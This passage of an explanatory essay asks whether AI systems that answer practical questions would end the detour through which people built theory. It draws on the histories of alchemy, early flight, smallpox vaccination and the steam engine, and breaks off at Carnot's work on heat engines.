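# How practical questions led to deep science, and whether a machine that answers questions makes understanding unnecessary

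## Practical questions, theory and oracles: the argument in outline

Many scientific theories can be traced back to a practical question. People trying to make gold, build faster ships or cure diseases ended up studying matter, fluids and the body far more deeply than they had planned. AI systems can now answer some questions without anyone doing that study. It is therefore unclear whether people will keep building theories, or need them, once a machine can supply the gold or the cure directly.

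A medieval alchemist could ask how to turn lead into gold knowing only that both metals are heavy and that one of them is precious. Answering the question required the idea of a chemical element, a basic substance that chemistry cannot change into another, and later the nuclear physics of the twentieth century. Lead and gold are both elements, so no amount of heating or mixing will convert one into the other. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* explains that a lead nucleus contains 82 protons and a gold nucleus 79, so turning lead into gold means removing exactly three. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does this unintentionally. When lead nuclei in its Large Hadron Collider narrowly miss each other at almost the speed of light, their electromagnetic fields sometimes knock three protons loose. Between 2015 and 2018 the collider made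 about 86 billion gold nuclei, or 29 picograms (trillionths of a gram), and each lasted a tiny fraction of a second.

### Easy to ask, hard to answer

A question can be easy to answer, such as whether it is raining, or easy to ask, because a person needs no theory to state it. The pattern concerns questions that are easy to ask. The gold question is one of these, although it was extremely hard to answer. By contrast, nobody could have asked "How does matter curve space-time?" before mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces and someone had thought of connecting it with gravity.

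In this report, a question is *practical* if it asks how to get something people want and can be stated without any theory. A child can ask why the sky is blue without knowing any theory, but that question isn't practical because it asks for an explanation.

A *theory* is a connected set of general claims that explains why things happen and applies beyond the case that prompted it. The idea of a chemical element, unlike a reliable recipe for bronze, belongs to a theory, because it explains why the alchemists' recipes failed and also applies to iron and oxygen. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (2024) defines a theory more loosely, as a predictive description of links between the things a science takes to exist, which need not explain why anything happens. The stricter definition suits the present question better, because under the looser one a machine that predicted well by tracking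 such links might already count as having a theory, and it would be hard to say what people would lose by relying on it.

### Knowing, predicting and understanding

Suppose a man takes an aspirin for a headache. He knows the pill works, because his doctor told him so and because it worked last time. This kind of knowledge requires almost no other knowledge. The philosopher Stephen Grimm points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) that a person can know it is raining while knowing very little about what rain is or when it will stop.

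A researcher who has run trials on thousands of headaches can do more than the patient. She can *predict* from the dose how soon the pain will probably fade, though she may still have no idea why it does.

*Understanding* is the ability to explain why something is so, to say what would be different under other conditions, and to apply the explanation to new cases. For example, a pharmacologist knows that aspirin blocks an enzyme the body uses to make prostaglandins, which make nerves more sensitive to pain and also help protect the stomach lining. He can therefore explain why aspirin relieves pain, and predict that it probably would not relieve a pain in which prostaglandins played no part. He can also predict that a drug he has never seen should ease pain if it blocks the same enzyme, and may also hurt the stomach, as ibuprofen does.

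In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) adopt a sharper test of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. By this test, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it whose characteristic consequences they recognise without exact calculations. An experienced car mechanic passes something like this test when she looks at an unfamiliar engine and sees roughly what will happen if a part fails.

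Good prediction is easy to mistake for understanding. In "The Theory of Everything", the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch imagines memorising a formula that gives the position of any planet at any time. The formula covers infinitely more cases than an archive of observations, but in his view knowing it gives no more understanding of why the planets move as they do.

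For many purposes, knowledge without understanding is enough. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, note that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and that they still use lithium without one. Doctors adopted both treatments because they worked. Heidari and Mohseni think understanding is useful in practice when something goes wrong, because people who know why a thing works can better foresee a failure, find its cause and correct it.

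### Four kinds of oracle

An *oracle* is a source, real or imagined, that correctly answers the questions people ask it. Oracles differ in what they provide along with the answer, and much of the disagreement about them arises because writers have different kinds in mind.

A *predicting oracle* gives only the outcome of an experiment described to it. Krenn and Champion imagine one that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. An alchemist with such an oracle could describe heating lead with sulphur, learn that no gold would appear, and move on to the next recipe without using fuel on the first. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* applies the word "oracle" to existing AI systems whose accurate predictions do not come from a theory that people can follow.

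With an *instructing oracle*, a person states a goal and learns how to reach it, but not why the method works. Physicists have come close to this in designing detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used AI to search for better detectors and collected more than 50 designs that, on paper, outperform the next-generation detectors planned by human experts.

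How well the physicists understand these designs is less clear. The 2023 paper reports that designs which had at first looked unorthodox turned out to make conceptual sense. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari says his team spent months on one of the AI's designs before realising that an added three-kilometre ring for circulating the light was probably exploiting a way of reducing noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier. Yet Krenn and Champion write that after half a year of analysis the team could compute that the designs worked but could not see why. Most likely, the physicists have worked out how some of the designs work but still lack the principle behind the collection. An instructing oracle can therefore leave people with only partial understanding.

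A *proving oracle* gives a mathematical answer together with a proof that others can check. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. All of Rubinstein's checks succeeded. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. Its November draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

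Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the machine checks show that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. Some philosophers would therefore reject the name "proving oracle". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and follow, and must give them insight. This is partly a dispute about a word, but either way, mathematicians now have an answer they can rely on but cannot yet explain to one another.

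An *explaining oracle* adds reasons, at whatever length and level the asker wants. Krenn and Champion propose building something like this, a Teacher AI that would take follow-up questions, draw diagrams and set exercises to find out how much the student had understood. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) describes a smaller step that already exists, a language model that writes readable code for generating a whole family of experiments. Earlier systems delivered a single design. Physicists can find the general rule in the language model's code and apply it to new problems.

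People have long disputed whether one person can give another understanding by explaining. The classicist and philosopher Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer as knowledge does. A teacher may explain diabetes perfectly well, and the students may still fail to see how it works. In Grimm's counterexample, a friend arrives late and says "traffic", and the other person understands the delay at once. The two cases are compatible if the result depends on what the listener already has in mind. A physicist and an alchemist could hear the same account of how lead loses three protons, and only the physicist would be able to use it.

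### The argument and where it can fail

The worry about oracles then runs as follows.

1. People ask for what they want, such as gold or a cure, and seldom for a theory.
2. They cannot get it directly.
3. They take a detour, in which they try things, fail, and study the matter until they see why. The detour produces theory.
4. An oracle gives people what they asked for and so removes the detour.
5. People therefore stop producing the theory, or the theory exists somewhere and nobody holds it.

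The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf offers some historical support for the first three steps in *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (Quanta Magazine, 2021). He describes knowledge flowing "uphill" from practice to principle. Engineers spent a long and confusing period improving steam engines before the laws of thermodynamics emerged, and shipbuilders relied on experience for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid motion.

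Step 5 covers two outcomes. If an AI system finds a detector design by search and nobody works out the principle, the theory may not exist, and getting it will take research. The argument for the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, already exists in public files, but people still have to understand it, which could take a very long time. Either outcome could lead to the world Heidari and Mohseni fear, in which no one could explain why a vaccine works or carry on if the oracle were withdrawn.

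The conclusion is also limited to what people would stop doing, and leaves open whether they would be worse off. Among people who accept all five steps, some could welcome the result because they see theory as only a means to practical ends, while others could be alarmed.

Step 3 is open to doubt because the detour may not have produced the theory. Answering the alchemists' question required nuclear physics, but that does not show that the question led anyone to it. Evans and Duede hold in their 2025 essay *After science* that curiosity drove the search for understanding and that control over nature often followed. Dijkgraaf himself gives an example of this. Einstein began with the idea that the laws of physics should hold for all observers. His general theory of relativity came long before satellite navigation, which would drift by about 7 miles a day without it.

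If most theory came from curiosity, an oracle that satisfied every practical want would not remove the main reason people develop theories. Krenn and Champion expect that scientists with an oracle that could predict everything would still want to understand how it reached its predictions. Evans and Duede, however, suspect that control without understanding could itself weaken the curiosity that leads people to new questions. In that case, oracles would do harm even if step 3 is wrong about the history.

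Step 4 can also fail, because an oracle may not remove the detour. The user of a predicting oracle still has to think up what to test, which is why Deutsch holds that such an oracle would replace experiments and leave the theorising to people. An instructing oracle threatens the detour more directly, but it may not remove it either. One set of true instructions for turning lead into gold describes a particle collider, and whoever built it would need much of the physics that the alchemist lacked. The collider would also make trillions of times too little gold for a piece of jewellery, so the alchemist would need some theory to come up with a better question. The detour is most likely to disappear when people can follow the instruction without understanding it and can judge the result for themselves, as with a pill that anyone can swallow and a clinical trial can test.

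## Alchemy, flight and healing: what each search produced

Alchemists wanted gold, inventors wanted to fly, and parents wanted their children to survive smallpox long before anyone had a theory that could help. Nuclear physics, aerodynamics and immunology now provide those theories. But success sometimes came before the theory, and the people who developed the theory often had other goals.

### Alchemy

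For much of the twentieth century, historians of science treated alchemy as superstition. *The Problem of Alchemy* (Newman, 2015) quotes several of them, including Alfred Rupert Hall, who thought belief in transmutation had been the greatest obstacle to a rational chemistry. The historians William Newman and Lawrence Principe have spent decades correcting this view. In the seventeenth century, "alchemy" and "chymistry" were largely two words for the same trade. Its members assayed ores, refined salts, distilled spirits and made pigments, acids and medicines. They also tried to make gold, which Robert Boyle, Isaac Newton, John Locke and Leibniz all took seriously. According to Newman, the earliest recorded uses of "research" for experimental work come from two chymical writers of the 1670s who were discussing spa water.

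Alchemists had reasons to think they could turn one metal into another. Distillations' *Gold, Secrecy, and Prestige*, a review of one of Principe's books, explains that they took metals to be compounds, for example of mercury and sulphur in varying proportions. Miners often found silver in lead ore and gold in silver ore, as if the metals were slowly ripening underground. If heat and water could change the proportions in a mine, a furnace might do the same faster. The premise was wrong, but for centuries nobody had good evidence against it.

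The alchemists' experiments were more orderly than their books suggest. American Scientist (2003) reviewed Newman and Principe's *Alchemy Tried in the Fire*, which draws on the laboratory notebooks that the American alchemist George Starkey kept in the 1650s. Starkey read the existing literature, formed a conjecture, tested it and drew a conclusion. He also tested processes that he believed God had revealed to him, and they did not always work. In print he hid his methods behind allegory and left out steps and ingredients. For instance, he treated Ovid's story of the god Vulcan catching his wife Venus and her lover Mars in a net as a recipe, in which Vulcan stood for fire, Mars for the iron used in refining antimony, and Venus for copper. The recipe produced a purple alloy with a net-like surface, which Newman reports that Newton made. The word "God" occurs only once in the 452 pages of Newton's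 two chymical notebooks, in a taunt that he copied from Starkey.

Wilhelm Homberg, the leading chemist at the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris from 1691 to 1715, was just as persistent. *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry* (Principe, 2015) describes how he tried to turn mercury into silver with an oil distilled from human faeces, and silver into gold with sunlight focused through an enormous burning lens. Homberg even claimed in print to have changed some mercury into gold, which no chemical process can do.

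Alchemists who thought they had made gold had to test it, since colour and shine were not proof. The usual assay was to melt the sample with lead, drive off the lead along with the other base metals, and weigh the bead of precious metal that remained, so a gold-maker needed a good balance. The Flemish physician Joan Baptista van Helmont held that weight is always conserved. Starkey learned from him to compare what went into a reaction with what came out, and Homberg took the habit from Starkey. Newman and Principe suggest, according to American Scientist, that Antoine Lavoisier then took it from Homberg. Lavoisier is the French chemist who usually gets the credit for this "balance sheet" method and for founding modern chemistry. If Newman and Principe are right, he got one of the methods that made chemistry exact from people who were trying to make gold.

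The search had other by-products. Inside Science's *Alchemy Renaissance* (2011) credits alchemists with perfecting distillation and using it to make powerful acids, which industry needed to separate metals from their ores. *Your Questions About Alchemy Answered* (Waldorf, 2016) recounts that the German alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus by distilling his own urine. Alchemy also helped Newton with his theory of colour, which had nothing to do with making gold. Boyle had taken chemical substances apart and put them together again. Newton copied Boyle's descriptions into the notebook where he recorded splitting white light into colours and recombining them, and he borrowed Boyle's unusual word for the recombining, "redintegration".

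Lavoisier's account of the elements, published in 1789, is the theory that bears most directly on gold. In the *Preface of the Author*, he says that he had meant only to reform the names of chemicals, but could not prevent the work from turning into a treatise on the elements. He declined to guess what matter ultimately consists of, and defined an element as "the last point which analysis is capable of reaching", that is, any substance that chemists had not yet managed to break down. Eddy, Mauskopf and Newman (2014) write in *An Introduction to Chemical Knowledge in the Early Modern World* that alchemists had already treated certain substances as indivisible in practice for centuries, because they could recover them from mixtures that seemed perfectly uniform.

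The table of simple substances in Lavoisier's *Elements of Chemistry* includes gold, lead and mercury, along with light and heat. He warned that the list was provisional, and conjectured that lime and similar "earths" might be metals combined with oxygen. Humphry Davy confirmed this for lime in 1808 by isolating calcium from it. Gold, too, counted as an element only as long as no one had broken it down. Lavoisier's definition made the alchemists' failures evidence that gold was an element, but it did not explain why they had failed.

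Principe finds no evidence that theory of this kind put an end to gold-making. Seventeenth-century theories of matter encouraged alchemists, because if everything consists of the same basic stuff, then anything should be able to turn into anything else. The pressure to stop came from administrators. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, who founded the Paris academy in 1666, forbade its members to work on the philosophers' stone, the substance that was supposed to turn base metals into gold. The chemists worked on it anyway. Bernard de Fontenelle, the academy's secretary in Homberg's time, wanted chemistry to be respectable, and respectable people associated gold-making with fraud. After Homberg died, Fontenelle wrote that Homberg had been too capable to pursue the stone.

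In a 2015 essay, Principe wrote that gold-making vanished from chemistry in the 1720s. But in *Rêves d'or* (2017), he reports that most of the academy's chemists researched transmutation until the 1770s, so they probably only stopped admitting it openly in the 1720s. In the middle of the nineteenth century, the academy's chemists gave serious attention to Cyprien-Théodore Tiffereau, who said he had made gold. They did so partly because Lavoisier's table had not settled the question and the chemical theories of the day had made transmutation look possible again.

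Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, discovered real transmutation while trying to learn how thorium, a radioactive metal, could keep giving off energy without running down. *The Cause and Nature of Radioactivity, Part I* (Rutherford and Soddy, 1902) describes how they added ammonia to a solution of a thorium salt, which made the thorium settle out as a solid. The remaining liquid contained almost no thorium, yet when they dried it, the residue was in some cases more than a thousand times as radioactive as the same weight of thorium oxide. They named the unknown substance in the residue thorium X. About three weeks later, they found that the thorium had recovered nearly all its radioactivity and the thorium X had lost nearly all of its.

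They then measured both changes day by day. After an irregular start, the activity of thorium X followed the equation

I = I₀e^(−λt)

where I₀ is the activity at the start, I the activity after time t, and λ a constant that fixes how fast it falls. Thorium X lost half its activity about every four days. At that rate a sample with 72 per cent of its original activity on the fourth day should have about 25.5 per cent on the tenth, and they measured 25.2. Meanwhile the thorium regained what it had lost at the same pace. Evidently the thorium was producing thorium X all the time, and the thorium X was decaying as fast as it formed. The rates did not seem to depend on the chemical state of the thorium, so the change had to be happening inside the atom. Soddy recalled many years later that Rutherford had told him not to call it transmutation, in case people took them for alchemists.

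No alchemist could have noticed any of this. Rutherford and Soddy's electrometer, which registers electric charge, could detect about a trillionth of the amount of matter that a balance could. They thought a product that the electrometer detected within hours might take geological ages to accumulate in a weighable amount. Furnaces could not change one element into another either, because rearranging a nucleus typically takes about a million times as much energy per atom as a chemical reaction.

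Nobody made gold on purpose until there were particle accelerators. Jowett (2025), in *Alchemy by pure light*, lists several successes, beginning with physicists who used the Harvard cyclotron in 1940 to make gold by firing neutrons at mercury. Mercury, Homberg's favourite starting material, was a good choice because it has only one proton more than gold. The 29 picograms that CERN reported in 2025 came from lead. Jowett gives a top rate of 280,000 gold nuclei a second for all the collider's experiments together, and at that rate a gram would take more than 300 million years to make. Most of these nuclei are unstable, because to become stable gold a lead nucleus must lose eight neutrons along with three protons, which hardly ever happens. The unstable nuclei have lifetimes of around a minute, and they usually hit the collider's equipment long before they would decay. Jowett adds that the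 purified lead in CERN's ion source costs more by weight than gold.

With gold, the theory came before the success, though the physicists who completed the theory were not trying to make gold.

### Flight

By the 1890s, anyone who wanted to fly could start from published measurements of lift. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had measured the lift of curved wings and printed a table of the results. He made about two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896. Many engineers thought the main obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. Octave Chanute, who introduced Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), recalled that those who looked into flight had soon reached this conclusion. Fifteen years before the lecture, the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower.

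Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, began with gliders. They obtained technical papers from the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 and used an equation from the literature to decide how big to make the wings:

L = k S V² C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S the area of the wing in square feet and V the speed of the air in miles per hour. Smeaton's coefficient, k, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that meets the air head-on at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, C, is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The Wrights took C from Lilienthal's table and used 0.005 for k, as he had.

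The Wright brothers' 1901 glider flew badly. NASA's *1901 Bicycle Tests* puts its lift at a third of what the brothers had calculated. They had designed it to carry its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-an-hour wind, with the wing at 5 degrees. According to NASA, it could barely lift itself in that wind, even at a much steeper angle.

Suspicion fell on k. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that the figure came from John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century engineer who had needed it for designing windmills, and that people had accepted it for almost 150 years. From their own flights the Wrights worked out a value of about 0.0033. NASA gets practically the same number from modern theory. The force on a flat plate is half the density of the air, times the square of the speed, times a drag coefficient of 1.28. With the density in the units engineers used (0.00237 slugs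 per cubic foot), and a factor of 88/60 to turn miles per hour into feet per second,

k = ½ × 1.28 × 0.00237 × (88/60)² ≈ 0.0033

The calculation also shows that k includes the density of air at sea level, so its value would be wrong on a high mountain. A user could not tell this from the old equation.

The design figures are enough to show how much of the missing lift the wrong k could explain. With the old value, a lift of 250 pounds at 15 miles per hour means that

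250 = 0.005 × 15² × S × C, so S × C ≈ 222

Keeping the same wing and the same C but putting in the corrected k gives

L = 0.0033 × 15² × 222 ≈ 165 pounds

A third of the predicted lift is about 83 pounds, so the glider fell short by about 167 pounds. Correcting k accounts for 85 of them, or roughly half. The rest must come from C, which would have to be about half the value the brothers had assumed. Because the two errors multiply, each one's share depends on which is corrected first. If C is corrected first, k accounts for only about a quarter of the shortfall.

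It is safest to treat one half as an upper limit, because the error in k may explain none of the shortfall. NASA says that Lilienthal used 0.005 in testing his wings. If he found C by measuring a lift and dividing it by 0.005 × S × V², his values of C would be too small by the same factor that his k was too big. Anyone who used the two together would then get the right lift for his wing, because the errors would cancel out.

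The Wrights tested this with a bicycle, as Wilbur Wright (1901) describes in the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*. They laid a bicycle wheel on its side and mounted on it a small curved wing and a flat plate two-thirds the wing's size, so that the air on the wing pushed the wheel one way and the air on the plate pushed it the other. They fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle and rode up and down at 12 to 15 miles an hour. By Lilienthal's table the two forces should have balanced with the wing at 5 degrees, but it took 18. A flat surface in place of the curved one needed 24 degrees, so the curve did help, though far less than the table predicted. Wilbur also looked up other people's measurements of k and found that several were close to 0.0033. The better number was already in print, but the brothers had no reason to prefer it until their glider failed.

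Wilbur told Chanute that he was now "absolutely certain" Lilienthal's table was seriously wrong, but better measurements corrected this mistake. Between September and December 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested more than fifty model wings. Their balance compared the lift of each model directly with the force on a flat plate in the same stream of air, so they could find C without knowing k. NASA reports that Lilienthal's figures were correct for the wing he had used, but they did not apply to a wing of a very different shape. The website *Kitty Hawk in a Box* mentions a belief that Wilbur toned down his criticism of Lilienthal before his lecture went to print.

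The Wrights used their own table to design the 1902 glider, which overcame the earlier problems, and the propellers for a powered aircraft. On 17 December 1903 Orville flew the aircraft for 12 seconds and about 120 feet. The aeronautical engineer Fred Culick considers the brothers' greatest technical contribution to be three-axis control, which let the pilot roll, pitch and turn the machine.

What the Wrights had was a set of good measurements, along with Newton's laws and a working knowledge of forces and torques. They did not have an explanation of why a wing lifts. The German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta, whose interest in the problem owed something to Lilienthal's glides, had calculated the lift on a thin curved plate in 1902. The Russian Nikolai Joukowski published the general result, now the Kutta-Joukowski theorem, in 1906:

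lift per unit of wingspan = ρ V Γ

In this equation ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed of the wing through it, and Γ is the circulation, which is found by adding up the speed of the air along a closed loop around the wing. If air moves faster over the top than underneath, the sum is not zero and the wing has lift. The mathematics alone allows any value of Γ. Kutta and Joukowski chose the value for which the air leaves the sharp rear edge smoothly, as real air does at small angles.

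From this one can calculate a lift coefficient without a wind tunnel. For a long, thin wing shaped like a shallow arc, it is about 2π(α + 2h), where α is the angle of the wing in radians and h is the height of the arc divided by the distance from the front edge to the back. (Modern coefficients are scaled differently from the C in the Wrights' equation.) A flat wing, with h = 0, has no lift when α is zero, but a curved wing has some even when it points slightly downwards. Lilienthal had claimed this and Wilbur confirmed it in his letter, but neither could have explained why.

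The same mathematics implies, absurdly, that a long wing should meet no resistance. Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, showed in 1904 how to avoid this result. Friction matters only in a thin layer next to the surface, called the boundary layer, where the speed of the air drops to zero. Outside this layer one can ignore friction and use the simpler equations. If the pressure rises too steeply towards the back of the wing, the slow air in the layer stops and turns back, and the main flow breaks away from the surface. The wing then loses lift and gains drag, which pilots call stalling. Prandtl came to the subject as a young engineer in a machine factory, where he worked on a suction system for removing wood shavings and wondered why the air would not follow the walls of a widening pipe.

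Most of this came too late for the Wrights. Prandtl gave his paper eight months after their first powered flight, and Joukowski's theorem followed two years later. Kutta's paper was in print by 1903, but in German, and there is no sign that the brothers knew of it. Prandtl's theory of how a wing's length affects its lift, which bears directly on their trouble with Lilienthal's table, came at the end of the First World War. In this theory, a wing of finite length has roughly 1/(1 + 2/A) times the lift given by the formula above, where A is the span divided by the width from front to back. The 1901 glider's wings were about 22 feet by 7, which makes the factor 0.61. The 1902 glider's were about 32 feet by 5, which makes it 0.76. The brothers had learned from their models that narrow wings do better, and the change gave them about a quarter more lift at the same angle.

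By 1903, general equations for the motion of fluids had existed for more than half a century. Nobody could solve them for a wing, so they were no help in building one.

### Healing

Smallpox killed a large share of the people who caught it, and survivors almost never caught it again. That observation suggested a remedy that needed no theory, which was to catch a mild case on purpose. Healers in China, India, Africa and the Ottoman Empire took material from a patient's sores and put it into a healthy person's nose or a scratch in the skin. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of the British ambassador in Constantinople, had her son inoculated there in 1718 and promoted the practice in London. In Boston the minister Cotton Mather learned of it from Onesimus, a West African man he held in slavery.

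Inoculation gave people real smallpox. Some of them died, and others infected their neighbours. People needed numbers to judge whether it was worth doing, and they collected them during the Boston epidemic of 1721. The doctor Zabdiel Boylston inoculated about 240 people, and six of them died, or one in forty. Of the nearly 6,000 Bostonians who caught smallpox in the ordinary way, 844 died, or about one in seven. Boylston's patients may have been healthier to begin with, but this is unlikely to account for so large a gap. Counting deaths showed that inoculation worked without explaining why, as wind tunnel tests later did for wings.

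Edward Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, found a safer way to protect people from smallpox. Local people said that milkmaids who had had cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, did not get smallpox. In May 1796 Jenner took matter from a cowpox sore on the hand of a milkmaid, Sarah Nelmes, and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps. In July he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and the boy did not get the disease. The experiment would be considered unethical today. Jenner published his cases in 1798, and within a few years doctors were vaccinating people across Europe and the Americas.

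Jenner did not know why vaccination worked, and this caused two problems. He believed it protected people for life, but by the 1820s and 1830s doctors were seeing smallpox in people they had vaccinated as children, and they learned from experience to revaccinate. The second, longer-lasting problem was that his method relied on a mild animal disease that happened to be closely related to a deadly human one, and nobody knew what to look for in the case of cholera or rabies. More than eighty years passed before anyone developed a widely used vaccine against a second disease.

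The germ theory of disease came in large part from work on alcohol. In 1856 a distiller in Lille, whose beet juice kept turning sour, asked the chemist Louis Pasteur for help. Under the microscope, Pasteur saw round globules of yeast in the good vats and much smaller bodies in the sour ones. He then studied the souring of sugar and found that a trace of the grey deposit from one batch would start the same change in a fresh one, where the deposit grew. Pasteur concluded that living things cause fermentation, and that different organisms cause different kinds. Many chemists, following Justus von Liebig, had regarded it as a kind of chemical decay.

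It is uncertain how far the distiller was responsible for this. In the 1840s Pasteur had discovered that some crystals come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and he had come to suspect that only living things produce one form without the other. Some products of fermentation come in only one form, and in his 1857 paper on fermentation he traced his interest in the subject to the crystals. He would most likely have studied fermentation without the sour vats, although they gave him plenty of material and a reason to hurry.

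From there the argument moved to disease in stages. Pasteur boiled broth in flasks with long, curved necks, which let in air but trapped dust, and the broth stayed clear until he tipped it into the dust. So the organisms came from outside rather than arising in the broth. The surgeon Joseph Lister read Pasteur's work and reasoned that wounds might go bad for the same reason as wine. In 1865 he began to dress open fractures with carbolic acid, and nine of the first eleven patients recovered with their limbs, at a time when such injuries often led to amputation or death. In 1876 the German doctor Robert Koch grew the anthrax bacterium outside the body for several generations and showed that the last of them still gave mice anthrax, which made it hard to argue that the microbe was only a symptom.

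Pasteur could now look for a mild form of a disease in the laboratory instead of relying on a natural one such as cowpox. Around 1880 his laboratory found that old cultures of the microbe that causes chicken cholera made hens only slightly ill, and that the hens afterwards resisted fresh cultures. Historians who have read the notebooks think that Pasteur's assistant Émile Roux did a good part of this work, and that it was more deliberate than the usual story, in which someone forgot the cultures over the summer holidays. In 1881, at Pouilly-le-Fort near Paris, Pasteur injected 24 vaccinated and 24 unvaccinated sheep with anthrax in front of an invited audience. Two days later the vaccinated sheep were alive, and the others were dead or dying.

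Theory guided this work less closely than Pasteur let people believe. He thought that exposure to oxygen weakened microbes, and gave the impression that he had made the sheep's vaccine that way. The historian Gerald Geison showed in *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995) that Pasteur's colleague Charles Chamberland had actually prepared the vaccine with potassium dichromate, a chemical poison. Pasteur also wrongly supposed that a first infection uses up some nutrient in the animal that the microbe needs, so that a second infection starves. In 1885 he treated the nine-year-old Joseph Meister against rabies, but he never saw the microbe that causes it, because it is a virus and too small for his microscopes.

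In 1890 Emil von Behring and Kitasato Shibasaburo, working in Berlin, published an experiment that refuted the starvation theory. They made animals immune to tetanus and injected serum from their blood into other animals, which also became immune. If immunity were a lack of something, adding serum could hardly produce it. The blood had to contain a substance that acts against the poison, which later researchers called an antibody. A few years earlier the Russian zoologist Élie Metchnikoff had watched cells in starfish larvae surround and attack a thorn, and argued that similar cells defend the body by eating microbes. Immunology grew out of these two discoveries. It eventually explained that Jenner's method worked because the cowpox and smallpox viruses are so alike that a body which has learned to recognise one also recognises the other.

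By then doctors had been vaccinating people for almost a century. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after a campaign that relied on a direct descendant of Jenner's method, though the theory had helped make the vaccine purer and easier to store.

### Which came first

Theory came before success in alchemy but after it in flight and healing, so reaching the goal did not always require theory. Making gold did, because it took a particle accelerator. The first powered flight required theory only if any table of measurements counts as theory, and success against smallpox did not require it at all.

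A likely reason for the difference is how much people could learn from a failure. A glider that produced a third of the expected lift was a partial success, and the Wrights could change the wing and measure whether the lift increased. Boylston could similarly count deaths. An alchemist whose recipe failed had no gold at all, and he couldn't tell whether the next recipe was closer because no recipe came any closer than another. Lavoisier touches on this in his preface, where he says that a child's false judgements bring pain or want, which correct them, but a false idea in science does its author no harm, so he can keep it for life unless he deliberately tests it. The Wrights were closer to the child's position, because poor lift showed them that something was wrong.

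The searches also differ in how much they contributed to the theory. Attempts to make gold gave chemistry equipment, techniques and probably the habit of weighing everything, but the nuclear physics came from people who were curious about radioactivity. Lilienthal's glides helped to interest Kutta in lift, while Prandtl's boundary layer theory began with the problem of removing wood shavings in a factory. Pasteur's work on fermentation grew out of both his research on crystals and a manufacturer's practical problem. These cases suggest that a practical need can lead to theory, but it did not do so alone in any of the three.

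Theory made the biggest difference after the first success. For eighty years Jenner's method worked against only one disease, but within about twenty years of Koch's work on anthrax, researchers developed vaccines or serums for chicken cholera, anthrax, rabies, diphtheria and tetanus. The Wrights' table covered only the shapes they had tested, while engineers could use Kutta's and Prandtl's equations to calculate the lift of a wing that nobody had built.

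## From a practical problem to a theory: the steps, and how often they happen

Work on steam engines went from a practical problem to a theory more directly than the searches for gold, flight or protection from smallpox, none of which led directly to a theory. The steps were roughly as follows.

1. People try to get what they want, and their attempts fail or work badly.
2. To find out why, they have to define some quantity and measure it.
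3. Someone stops asking how to improve the device and asks what the best possible result would be.
4. The answer turns out not to depend on the device.
5. Other people use the answer on problems that have nothing to do with the first one.

### Steam

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed a piston into the resulting partial vacuum. The engine worked, but it burned so much coal that it was expensive to run far from a coalfield. Engineers came to compare engines by their "duty", the weight of water an engine could lift one foot by burning a bushel of coal. John Smeaton measured the engines of his day and improved them by adjusting the proportions of their parts.

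In the 1760s James Watt found the main fault in Newcomen's steam engine. The jet of cold water that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder at every stroke, so much of the next lot of steam went into warming it up again. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel instead, a design he patented in 1769. He and his partner Matthew Boulton then charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal that a new engine saved over an old one, so both sides had good reason to measure how much coal the engines used. By modern reckoning, Newcomen's engines turned less than 1 per cent of the heat in the coal into work and Watt's perhaps 3 per cent, but nobody at the time knew how much higher the figure could go.

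In 1824, Sadi Carnot, a young French military engineer, tried to find out whether there was a limit to how far steam engines could be improved. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, he complained that attempts to improve them were still "directed almost by chance". He wanted an answer that would hold for every conceivable heat engine, whatever it used in place of steam. His interest was practical and partly patriotic, since he thought England owed much of its wealth and power to steam engines.

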